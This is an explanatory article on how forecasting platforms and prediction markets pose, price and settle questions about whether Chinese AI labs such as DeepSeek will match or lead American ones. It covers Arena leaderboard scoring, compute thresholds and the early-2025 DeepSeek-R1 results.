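# Forecasting questions on whether a Chinese lab will reach or lead the AI frontier

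## How a question about AI leadership is asked, priced and settled

Since 2023, forecasters and traders have put odds on whether a Chinese company's AI models will match or overtake the best American ones by a stated date. The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and their main American rivals are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. People in the field call the most capable current models the frontier, but they have no agreed way to measure it. Some questions use the amount of computation spent on training a model. Many later ones use Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

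The questions appear on Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket, Kalshi and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These platforms all publish percentages, but they produce them in different ways. Each question has its own resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether it ends Yes or No, so two questions with almost the same title can have opposite answers on the same day.

### From forecasts and trades to a percentage

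Metaculus asks its users for probabilities, and no money changes hands. It publishes the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the Community Prediction. In Metaculus's own example, two forecasters start at 80% and 60%, which gives a median of 70%. A third joins at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%, halfway between the remaining two. The median depends on how many forecasts are on each side of it and hardly at all on how extreme they are, so a third forecast of 1% would also have lowered it to 60%.

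Only administrators can settle a question on Metaculus. Besides Yes and No, they can choose Ambiguous, when nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled, when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Neither Ambiguous nor Annulled counts towards anyone's score.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the American policy research organisation RAND, similarly collects probabilities from volunteers, publishes a combined forecast, and scores participants on their accuracy once the answer is known.

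Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Manifold uses play money, called mana, and its users usually trade with an automated market maker, which is software that always quotes a price. In the simplest version, the software holds a pool of Yes shares and a pool of No shares and keeps their product constant. With 100 shares in each pool, the price of Yes is 50%. A user who bets 10 mana on Yes adds 10 shares to each pool, then takes out Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The user gets about 19 Yes shares, leaving about 91 Yes and 110 No shares in the pools, and the price rises to about 55%. If the pools were ten times as large, the same bet would move the price by about half a percentage point.

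The person who writes a Manifold question usually also decides the answer. In *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, Mantic's copy of one such question, the creator promised to follow Kalshi's result for the equivalent market, except that two tied companies would each get 50%. When a trader commented that Kalshi's rules treated a tie differently, the creator confirmed the exception.

Polymarket and Kalshi use real money and an order book, a list of the prices at which people currently offer to buy and sell. Polymarket's traders pay in cryptocurrency. Kalshi takes dollars, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, supervises it. On both, a winning share pays $1, so a buyer of Yes at 12 cents and a buyer of No at 88 cents together fund one complete contract. ClearMarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* preserves in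 full a Polymarket contract in which Yes was priced at 12 cents on 3 June 2026. At that price, someone who thinks the true chance is 20% expects to gain 8 cents on each Yes share, while someone who thinks it is 5% does better buying No. If enough people trade on such differences, the price settles near a probability that reflects traders' collective belief.

The contract's price is only roughly a probability. The highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts are rarely the same, a gap called the bid-ask spread. Struct, which keeps an undated copy of the same contract, lists about two days of trades in which Yes sold for 6 to 7 cents and No for 91.2 to 94 cents. A No share at 91.2 cents implies a nearly 9% chance of Yes, so the implied chance ranged from 6% to nearly 9% within about two days. Where few people trade, a small order can also move the price.

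Kalshi settles its own contracts under their published terms. Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain protocol that accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it. According to Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, though ClearMarket records a whitelist of approved proposers for the contract on Chinese companies. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objector has to post an equal bond, which opens a second round of proposal and challenge. If there is a second objection, holders of UMA's token debate for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 more. A disputed contract takes four to six days to settle. A proposer who was wrong or too early loses the whole bond. Polymarket can clarify the rules while trading is open, as long as it does not change the fundamental intent of the question.

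### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the rankings.

LMSYS, the research group that launched the site in May 2023, at first scored the votes with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from LMSYS, explains the move to the Bradley–Terry model. Unlike chess players, most AI models don't change after release, and the site has a record of every vote. The Bradley–Terry method therefore takes all the votes together, ignores their order, and finds the scores that make the observed results most likely. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

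The scores have a direct meaning. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, the model predicts that A wins a vote between them with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 39 points, the exponent is −39/400, or −0.0975. Ten to that power is about 0.80, and 1/1.80 is about 0.56, so the formula predicts that users will prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. For a gap of 13 points, ten to the power −0.0325 is about 0.93, and the probability is about 52%. A gap of 400 points gives 91%. The formula uses only the difference between scores. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the familiar chess range, a step it describes as purely cosmetic.

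The gaps at the top of the table are small on this scale. In its main text table of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of another Google model. A seven-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51%. No Chinese model was in the top fifteen. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481 points, and by the formula Gemini 4 Carbon would beat it in about 57% of votes. A company can therefore rank well below the leader even when users prefer its model's answers in more than 40% of direct comparisons. How well such preferences measure capability is disputed.

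Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires that a model be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes, usually more, before its score appears, so a new model does not enter the table on the day of its release. Developers can test unreleased models anonymously and get the results privately. A laboratory's very strong model may therefore have no effect on a contract's outcome if it is unreleased or was released only a day before the deadline.

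Because the votes are a sample, each score has a margin of error. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboard, computes 95% confidence intervals. If the voting could be repeated many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the model's true score. The width depends mainly on the number of votes, and four times as many votes roughly halve it. On 5 December 2025, a mirror of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed a Google model first at 1,491 ± 7 and an xAI model second at 1,481 ± 7. These intervals overlap from 1,484 to 1,488, so the votes did not establish which model was better.

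The site has changed how it shows this uncertainty. It used to let models share a rank, and on 16 October 2025 LMArena listed two models at number one. Arena says it now gives every model its own rank, in order of score, and a separate "rank spread" showing the best and worst places the model could plausibly hold. The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. In the December table, the xAI model's upper limit, 1,488, was above the leader's lower limit, 1,484, so its best place was first. An Anthropic model in third, at 1,471 plus or minus 8, had an upper limit of only 1,479, so its best place was second.

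This change of display affects contracts that refer to ranks. Kalshi's 2024 contract on the top model, which Mantic quotes, used the rank column, and a tie between companies meant No for both. In March 2024 two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 shared first place with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, so neither company would have won at that point. The rank column in the present display can't show ties, so there would be a winner under the same terms.

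Arena also offers each table with or without style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that voters tend to like long, well-formatted answers, so a model can gain points through presentation. They correct for this by adding the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which then estimates how much each feature influences votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. The length difference is divided by the combined length of both answers, so a 20-word gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 words than between answers of 20 and 40.

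Length mattered most. With the adjustment on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, since an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. But it can change which model ranks first, so a contract has to specify whether the adjustment is on.

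Arena also changes its calculation while contracts are open. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 the site began giving more weight to votes on models that appear less often, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it converts into contests between two models, and warned that scores would shift slightly as it added two months of earlier votes. A slight shift can reverse the order of two models that are a few points apart.

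### What one rule decides

The Polymarket contract on Chinese companies is about 200 words long, and nearly every clause specifies something that a reader of the title might take for granted. ClearMarket has the full text.

The rule first defines which companies count as Chinese. It lists eleven, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Xiaomi and MiniMax, without limiting the definition to them. It excludes companies that do not have their headquarters in China or do not primarily belong to the Chinese technology sector. A start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore would probably not count. Neither would an American company that topped the table with a model built on freely available Chinese weights, because the test is who owns the model. A similar contract, in Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, does not define who counts as Chinese and leaves such cases to whoever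 settles it.

The next choice is which table to use. Arena publishes dozens, by task and by language, and this contract uses the overall text table with style control off. On 21 December 2025 a Baidu model ranked first, with 1,503 points, on one of LMArena's smaller text tables, which drew on about 52,000 votes when the main table had more than 4.7 million. The model had only 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points either way and a rank spread from 1 to 38. A headline saying that a Chinese model was number one would have been accurate that day but irrelevant to a contract of this kind. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* also treats style control on as the site's default, so a trader who opens the leaderboard without changing that setting may be looking at the wrong scores.

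The contract settles on the score alone, regardless of the rank spread. It would settle Yes if a Chinese model led by one point, even if the intervals overlapped almost completely. This makes settlement easy, but it also means chance in the voting can decide a close race.

The timing clause probably affects the odds more than any other. This is an any-time question, which resolves Yes if a Chinese model leads at any point between the opening of the market and 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. The contract in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* is a snapshot question, which depends only on the table at noon on 31 January 2026. If a Chinese model took first place in August and lost it a week later, an any-time contract would pay out, but a snapshot contract for the end of the year would not. With the same table, tie rule and final deadline, an any-time question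 is always at least as likely to resolve Yes as a snapshot question, and its odds should be higher whenever the lead might change hands. However, a later sentence in the question ranks the models at "the market's check time", which suggests a single check. The any-time reading fits the rest of the text better, but the phrase could lead to a dispute.

Ties are more common than one might expect because the public table shows scores as whole numbers. On 22 November 2026, the third and fourth models on Arena's text table both scored 1,512. Here a Chinese model must be strictly ahead. In the June contract on Accrue, a tie for first was enough for Yes. The January contract broke ties by alphabetical order of company name, so Alibaba would have beaten Google and Z.ai would have lost to every American rival.

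If the leaderboard is down when the check is due, the Polymarket contract stays open until the site returns. If the site never returns, the contract resolves by "another resolution source", which the rule does not name. The contract in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* instead resolves No if the leaderboard is gone for good. Metaculus's general policy is that its administrators try to replace a defunct source with a working equivalent, unless the question rules this out.

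### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of how good the forecast was is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast as a fraction, and *o* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 12% scores 0.12², or 0.0144, if the question resolves No, and (0.12 − 1)², or 0.7744, if it resolves Yes. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Some scorers add the squared errors for both Yes and No, which doubles these figures, so comparing results across platforms requires knowing which version each one uses.

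Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score for a forecast of *p* is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so moving the forecast away from *q* in either direction makes the expected score worse. The second term is largest for an even chance and close to zero for a near-certainty, so a low score can come from skill or from easy questions. Metaculus reports an average of 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, about what a forecaster would get by giving the right answer 67% every time. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because an event correctly given a 12% chance still happens about one time in eight, and the forecast then scores badly.

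## 2023 and 2024: Metaculus questions that defined the frontier by training compute

Metaculus opened its first question of this kind on 2 May 2023. LMSYS launched the site that became Arena that same month, so there was no established leaderboard to settle the question. The early questions instead relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

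Developers often keep the figure secret, but outsiders can estimate it if they know the size of the model and how much text went into it. For most language models the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest LLaMA model of February 2023 had 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words and parts of words), which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, the leading model that spring. The title of the 2023 Metaculus question *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* gives 10²⁶ FLOP as about five times GPT-4's training compute, which puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

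### Where the bar lay

A Manifold market that copies a related Metaculus question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the companies that met the definition on 28 April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would also meet it if their training compute grew about tenfold.

The copy gives no threshold in FLOP, but one can be estimated roughly from the second group. Yandex's largest model had 100 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Ten times that is close to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Ten times Meta's figure is over a quarter of GPT-4's compute. The lower estimate fits later events better.

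### Three questions that resolved early

On 2 May, the user PeterWildeford (2023) asked, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* The question could have run until the end of 2025 but resolved Yes on 6 September 2023. The Community Prediction was 85%, from 43 forecasters.

The trigger was probably Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released that day. A commenter on another Manifold market, *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important*, cited a sister Metaculus question as evidence that the Emirates had the first frontier model from outside the United States. Falcon 180B had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's compute. It was also less capable than GPT-4. Anyone who took "non-democracy" to mean China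 would have misread the result.

On 30 May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) opened the narrower question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* It attracted more forecasters (136 by Metaculus's later count, 158 in an earlier Metaculus copy). The Community Prediction was 83%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 72% to 90%. The question resolved Yes on 28 May 2024, 19 months before the deadline.

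Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved Yes on 15 February, meaning that Metaculus had recognised a Chinese model as frontier. The 37 forecasters put the probability at 81%, and the middle half of their forecasts fell between 65% and 90%.

Oddly, the lab question stayed open for another 103 days, although a company that has trained a frontier model would seem to be a frontier lab. Either the two questions had different criteria, or the administrators were slow to apply to the lab question what they had accepted for the model question. In both cases, someone who treated the two titles as equivalent would have been wrong about the date by more than three months.

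The February result came early in a question that had almost three years to run. If forecasters had thought a qualifying model equally likely to appear at any time in that period, their overall forecast of 81% would have implied only about a 5% chance in the first five weeks. They may simply have been surprised, but some of their doubt may have been about whether an existing model already qualified, rather than about how fast Chinese developers would progress.

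### Why a tenth of GPT-4 was a low bar

A lab could reach 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a modest cluster. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip at the time, performs at most about 312 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that, 2,000 chips reach the threshold in about three months. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023).

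Training compute is also a poor measure of a model's capability, because two developers can use the same amount and get very different results depending on their data, methods and later training. A Yes therefore showed that a Chinese company had obtained the hardware and completed a large training run, but not that its model was among the best. Both Chinese questions resolved Yes during a period when Chinese models trailed American ones. On the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average and never less than four.

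The bar became easier to clear every year. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would fall to a fiftieth after one year and 1/250 after two. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 250 times the estimated bar, in line with that rate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which opened that September, set its threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 500 times the estimated bar.

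Governments that regulate by compute have the same difficulty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. It also finds that a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date would capture a much steadier number of models each year.

Forecasters could also have used a moving threshold. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list of proposed questions from December 2023, counts a lab as leading if its compute is at least a hundredth of the largest run's. That threshold would have risen from 2 × 10²³ FLOP with GPT-4 as the largest run, well below the bar estimated above, to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with Grok 4, well above it. A moving threshold is harder to apply because someone must establish the compute of the largest run as well as the candidate's, and the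 leading companies seldom publish these figures.

In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, and in late 2025 the forecast was six. That is too low for a fixed threshold, because four companies had qualified in April 2023, and by 2025 Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all trained models on more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Either the question used a definition that rose with the frontier, or its 67 forecasters had not updated their forecasts.

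### Measuring the distance instead

Some Metaculus questions from the same period came closer to what a policymaker would want to know. One, which opened on 19 June 2023, was about the delay between the first Western model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and the first Chinese one. The median forecast was 11.6 months, with the middle half of the distribution between 6.6 and 16.1. Because the answer depends on when Western developers reached the threshold, a Chinese developer could not do well merely by reaching it years later. But only 14 people took part, and the question was still unresolved after it closed in January 2025.

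A question listed beside it was about when a Chinese model would beat GPT-4's few-shot score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Few-shot means the model sees a few solved examples before it answers. The median date was 20 February 2025. This question measured performance, so a developer could not satisfy it through spending alone, but the bar was fixed. GPT-4's score dates from March 2023, and a Chinese model that beat it two years later might be well behind the best American models at that time.

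In January 2025 Metaculus tried a third measure. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) compares the largest model from an authoritarian country with the largest from any other country. The median of 23 forecasters was 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than GPT-4's training compute but only about 6% of Grok 4's, and runs in 2030 will probably be larger still, so taken literally the forecast is for near parity. It seems more likely that the forecasters were thinking of the models they knew, or that the scale influenced them, since it offered no precise values above 5 × 10²⁶. An absolute difference is hard to interpret when training compute grows fivefold a year, and a ratio or a delay in months would have been clearer.

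A question about a compute threshold can also depend on a government policy that is later revoked. On 15 February, Metaculus (2024) opened a question that relied on a US government finding about the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The forecast stood at 90% when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump had that day revoked the executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

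### Who wanted the answers

Metaculus includes the China lab question in a series it runs with the Effective Institutions Project, which researches how to improve decisions at the world's most powerful institutions. According to Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023), the questions come from the project's newsletter, *The Observatory*, and the forecasts should help the project and others make strategic decisions. The series began on 10 October 2023, more than four months after the question opened, so the project probably adopted the question rather than commissioning it.

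The January 2024 question on a frontier Chinese model belongs to a tournament that Metaculus ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the risks of frontier AI. *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* (2023), by christian and Will Aldred, says IAPS hoped to learn, among other things, how Chinese systems would compare with those of front-runners like OpenAI and whether there would be major state-sanctioned smuggling of AI chips. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) also lists more effective US policy as an aim.

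IAPS concentrated on chips because they were the focus of US export controls. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted sales of the machinery for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Grunewald and Phenicie argue that a developer needs tens of thousands of AI chips to build a frontier system. If that is right, how far the controls can hold Chinese developers back depends largely on China's ability to make its own chips. In late 2023 Chinese chipmakers' best process was of a generation that TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, had brought into volume production in 2018.

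Erich Grunewald, who wrote the tournament's questions, chose ones that were correlated with China's ability to make AI chips at scale, largely uncorrelated with each other, and easy to resolve unambiguously. The first two criteria are hard to satisfy together. If two questions each have a correlation of 0.8 with the same underlying ability, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is still 0.64. To reduce this overlap, the first round covered many stages of the industry. One question was about whether a Chinese firm would sell an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine before 2033, which only the Dutch company ASML can currently make. Others were about Nvidia's revenue from China and how many wafers the Chinese foundry SMIC would ship.

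The second round opened on 11 January 2024 and covered what Metaculus called "broader themes of Chinese AI capability". The announcement listed the frontier model question first. According to Metaculus, the tournament grew to 27 questions and had a prize pool of $0. With no prize money and some questions running until 2033, forecasters had little to gain from careful research beyond a better score many years later. That may be why the second-round questions attracted only a few dozen people each.

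### Chips, cloud computing and a premise that came true

Two of the second-round questions were about how a Chinese firm would have trained a frontier model, on the condition that one did so by a certain date. Forecasters answering a conditional question consider only the cases in which the condition holds, and the question is usually annulled if it doesn't.

The first question was about American cloud computing. Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying certain chips, but those companies may still be able to rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad. Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) covered models trained before 2025, and 26 forecasters put the chance that one of them had used US cloud compute at 15%. It resolved No on 1 January 2025. That is limited evidence that no such model existed, because Chinese developers seldom say where they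 train their models, so the use of a rented cluster could easily go unreported.

The other conditional question, which Metaculus set to close at the end of 2026, was about whether a Chinese frontier model would have been trained primarily on Chinese chips. The forecast was 53.8% with 22 forecasters, according to an early copy from Metaculus, and 71% with 27 forecasters.

Assuming the same definition applied, the recognition of a frontier Chinese model on 15 February 2024 changed what these percentages meant. If the premise has an 81% chance and the conditional forecast is 54%, the chance that the premise and the forecast outcome both happen is 0.81 × 0.54, or about 44%. Once the premise has been met, the same 54% forecast is simply the chance of that outcome.

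An early Yes on the premise meant that the first qualifying model had probably been trained on Nvidia chips, because Chinese companies had bought many of these before the controls or in versions designed to comply with them. But the question requires only one qualifying model trained mainly on Chinese chips, and others could appear over the almost three years that remained. If each new model had an independent 10% chance of having been trained mainly on Chinese chips, the chance of at least one would be 10% with a single model, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Models from the same few companies are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, more models pass a low, fixed threshold each year, which raises the odds even if Chinese chips do not improve.

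The forecast seems to have kept rising. On 5 September 2025 Metaculus opened a short question about it, *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025). The 84 forecasters, some of them bots, put the chance at 44%, which suggests that the forecast was then near 85%. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia, and it expects manufacturing limits to keep domestic chips expensive to produce at scale. The forecast could be high without Chinese chips becoming the norm, since a single model from a single firm would be enough for a Yes.

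Forecasters were more confident about purchases of domestic chips. A Manifold copy of *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* defines a large order as more than 20,000 chips designed and made in China, close to the number that trained GPT-4. The Metaculus forecast was 95%, from 38 forecasters, compared with 31% for a large order of chips from the United States or its allies. By September 2025 the forecast for domestic chips was 99.9%. But a company could order domestic chips to run existing models for customers and still train new ones on Nvidia hardware.

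## October 2024 to February 2025: the DeepSeek-R1 surprise

In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question based on Arena's leaderboard instead of a compute threshold. It asked whether a Chinese model would rank in the top three within 12 months, and its forecasters' final estimate was 30%. DeepSeek's R1 reached the top three on 23 January 2025, 108 days after the question opened. The Hangzhou start-up had released the model three days earlier for anyone to download.

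R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each problem many times, software checked the answers, and training made the successful approaches more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this raised an early version's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

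### A top-three place within 12 months

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) required a model to rank 1, 2 or 3 in Arena's "Overall" category and be listed there under a Chinese organisation. An organisation counted as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least 50% under mainland ownership or control. A foreign company's model also qualified if its Chinese subsidiary had done most of the development.

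This definition is broader than the one in Polymarket's 2026 contract. DeepSeek qualified on the location of its headquarters alone, but a start-up that had moved its headquarters to Singapore and kept most of its research in Beijing would also have counted.

The 12-month period started on the date of each forecast. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), a forecast from 31 October 2024 covers the year to 31 October 2025 and expires after 30 days. Forecasters should lower their probability as a fixed deadline approaches, but here the time remaining never shrank, so any change in the combined forecast came from new opinions or from a change in whose forecasts were still current.

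The forecast changed little, from about 28% early on 31 October to 24% three weeks later and 30% at the end. Individual forecasts differed from each other by far more than that. On 31 October, one forecaster entered 25%, while the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded another at 4%.

Caution was understandable that autumn because Google and OpenAI kept replacing each other at the top. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* describes how a new version of ChatGPT-4o took first place on 21 November from a Google model from 15 November, then lost it to Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in early December. Each company could also have several versions near the top at once, which left less room for other labs.

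The final forecast of 30% is harder to excuse, because R1 had been public for three days and DeepSeek had published test results close to o1's. But the question drew only 231 forecasts from 88 people, an average of fewer than three each, so many of them had probably not returned to it since the release. A single Yes resolution doesn't prove the forecast was wrong, though its Brier score of 0.49 is poor.

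Forecasters might have paid more attention to how quickly the gap was closing. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses data from Stanford's AI Index, puts the best American model 103 Arena points ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 23 points ahead in February 2025. By Arena's formula, the American model's expected win rate against the Chinese one fell from 64% to 53%. But R1 accounts for part of that fall, so the trend was less obvious in October 2024 than it looks now.

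### Third by rank, perhaps fourth by score

The criteria describe a model "within the top 3 models" and then require that its "Rank" be 1, 2 or 3. These were different conditions at the time because Arena still let models share a rank. It counted one model as better than another only if the first model's confidence interval lay entirely above the second's.

A later table shows how much this could help. On 22 June 2025, Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) listed two Google models in the lead, with scores of 1,480 and 1,446, and five models tied for third, with scores from 1,427 down to 1,419. One of the five was a new DeepSeek model, which scored 1,421, plus or minus 7. Its upper limit of 1,428 was below the lower limits of both Google models (1,474 and 1,441), so they counted as better. Two OpenAI models also scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's, but they did not count as better because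 their lower limits (1,423 and 1,421) were below 1,428. DeepSeek therefore ranked third with the fifth-highest score.

R1's position in January was probably slightly weaker than the rank suggests. AI Code to Success, in *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, gives it 1,357 points on 24 January, five more than o1. That article is a short republished summary and not a strong source, but the score is close to R1's May score of 1,355. Jiang, in *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store*, reports that R1 trailed only two Google Gemini models. These were probably Gemini-Exp-1206 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had just taken the lead, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* (2025).

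Jiang does not rule out that another model shared third place with a slightly higher score. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT-4o, which had led the table two months earlier. A Polymarket contract, preserved in Struct's *DeepSeek better than all OpenAI models before March*, also suggests this. It paid out if any DeepSeek model outscored every OpenAI model by 28 February, and Polymarket would have had little reason to offer it if R1 had already done so.

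Being new probably helped R1's rank too, because a model with few votes has a wide margin of error. In Arena's table of 18 May 2025, which *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reproduces, R1 had 19,066 votes and a margin of 3 or 4 points, while a Tencent model with 2,452 votes had a margin of 10. After only a few days of voting, R1's margin was presumably closer to the Tencent model's. With a score of 1,357 and a margin of 10, R1's upper limit would be 1,367. A rival at 1,365 with a margin of 4 would have a lower limit of 1,361, so it would not count as clearly better. If R1's margin were 3, its upper limit would be 1,360, and the same rival would push it down a place.

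The question would still have resolved Yes if R1 had narrowly missed in January, because DeepSeek's June 2025 model also ranked third, within a year of the question's opening. R1 had fallen to eighth by 18 May because American companies had released stronger models, although its own score had barely changed. A question about the table on that date would have resolved No, as DeepSeek's other leading model ranked seventh.

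With style control on, R1 ranked even higher, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it shared first place with o1 and Gemini-Exp-1206 on 24 January. RAND's criteria did not mention style control, but R1 was in the top three either way. A question that counted a tie for first place with style control on would have resolved Yes within days of R1's release.

### Six ways to match o3

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, but did not release it until the following April. *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance* opened on Manifold Markets shortly after the announcement, with a deadline at the start of February. It would resolve yes if a major Chinese developer reported a result that equalled or beat o3's on any one of six tests. The developer's own report was sufficient, even if traders suspected that test questions had leaked into the training data.

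The thresholds appear below with the results that *DeepSeek-R1* gives for R1 and o1.

| Test | Type of task | Threshold (o3) | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 71.7% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,727 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| AIME 2024 | School mathematics competition | 96.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.7% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
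| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 25.2% | No result | No result |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | Visual puzzles | 87.5% | No result | No result |

R1 fell well short of all four thresholds for which DeepSeek published results. On AIME 2024, o3 solved 29 of the 30 problems and R1 solved about 24. R1's Codeforces rating was 698 points below o3's. Codeforces ratings work much like Arena scores, so o3 would be expected to beat R1 about 98% of the time. The organisers of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI keep their problems private, so a developer can't simply run the tests and announce a score.

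The rules also allowed "aggressive" use of extra computation at answering time, which might have given the market another way to resolve Yes. DeepSeek tried a version of this with R1-Zero, an earlier model that it trained without human-written examples. When the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts, R1-Zero scored 86.7% on AIME, ten points short. The market also seemed to require pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, though its creator was unsure about this.

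Before R1 came out, the price was 20%, with 15 traders. One of them pointed out that DeepSeek had a much better base model on the way and had not yet publicly applied its reinforcement learning method to it. The trader thought that matching o3 by the end of January was plausible but would be "a real time crunch". The trader was right about the method. DeepSeek built R1 on its new model, V3, and R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, up from V3's 39.2%, but this was not enough to match o3.

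After the release, another trader posted R1's results next to the thresholds. The probability on Manifold Markets was 2% in late January, with 21 traders. No other Chinese developer announced a qualifying result before the deadline, so the rules required a No resolution.

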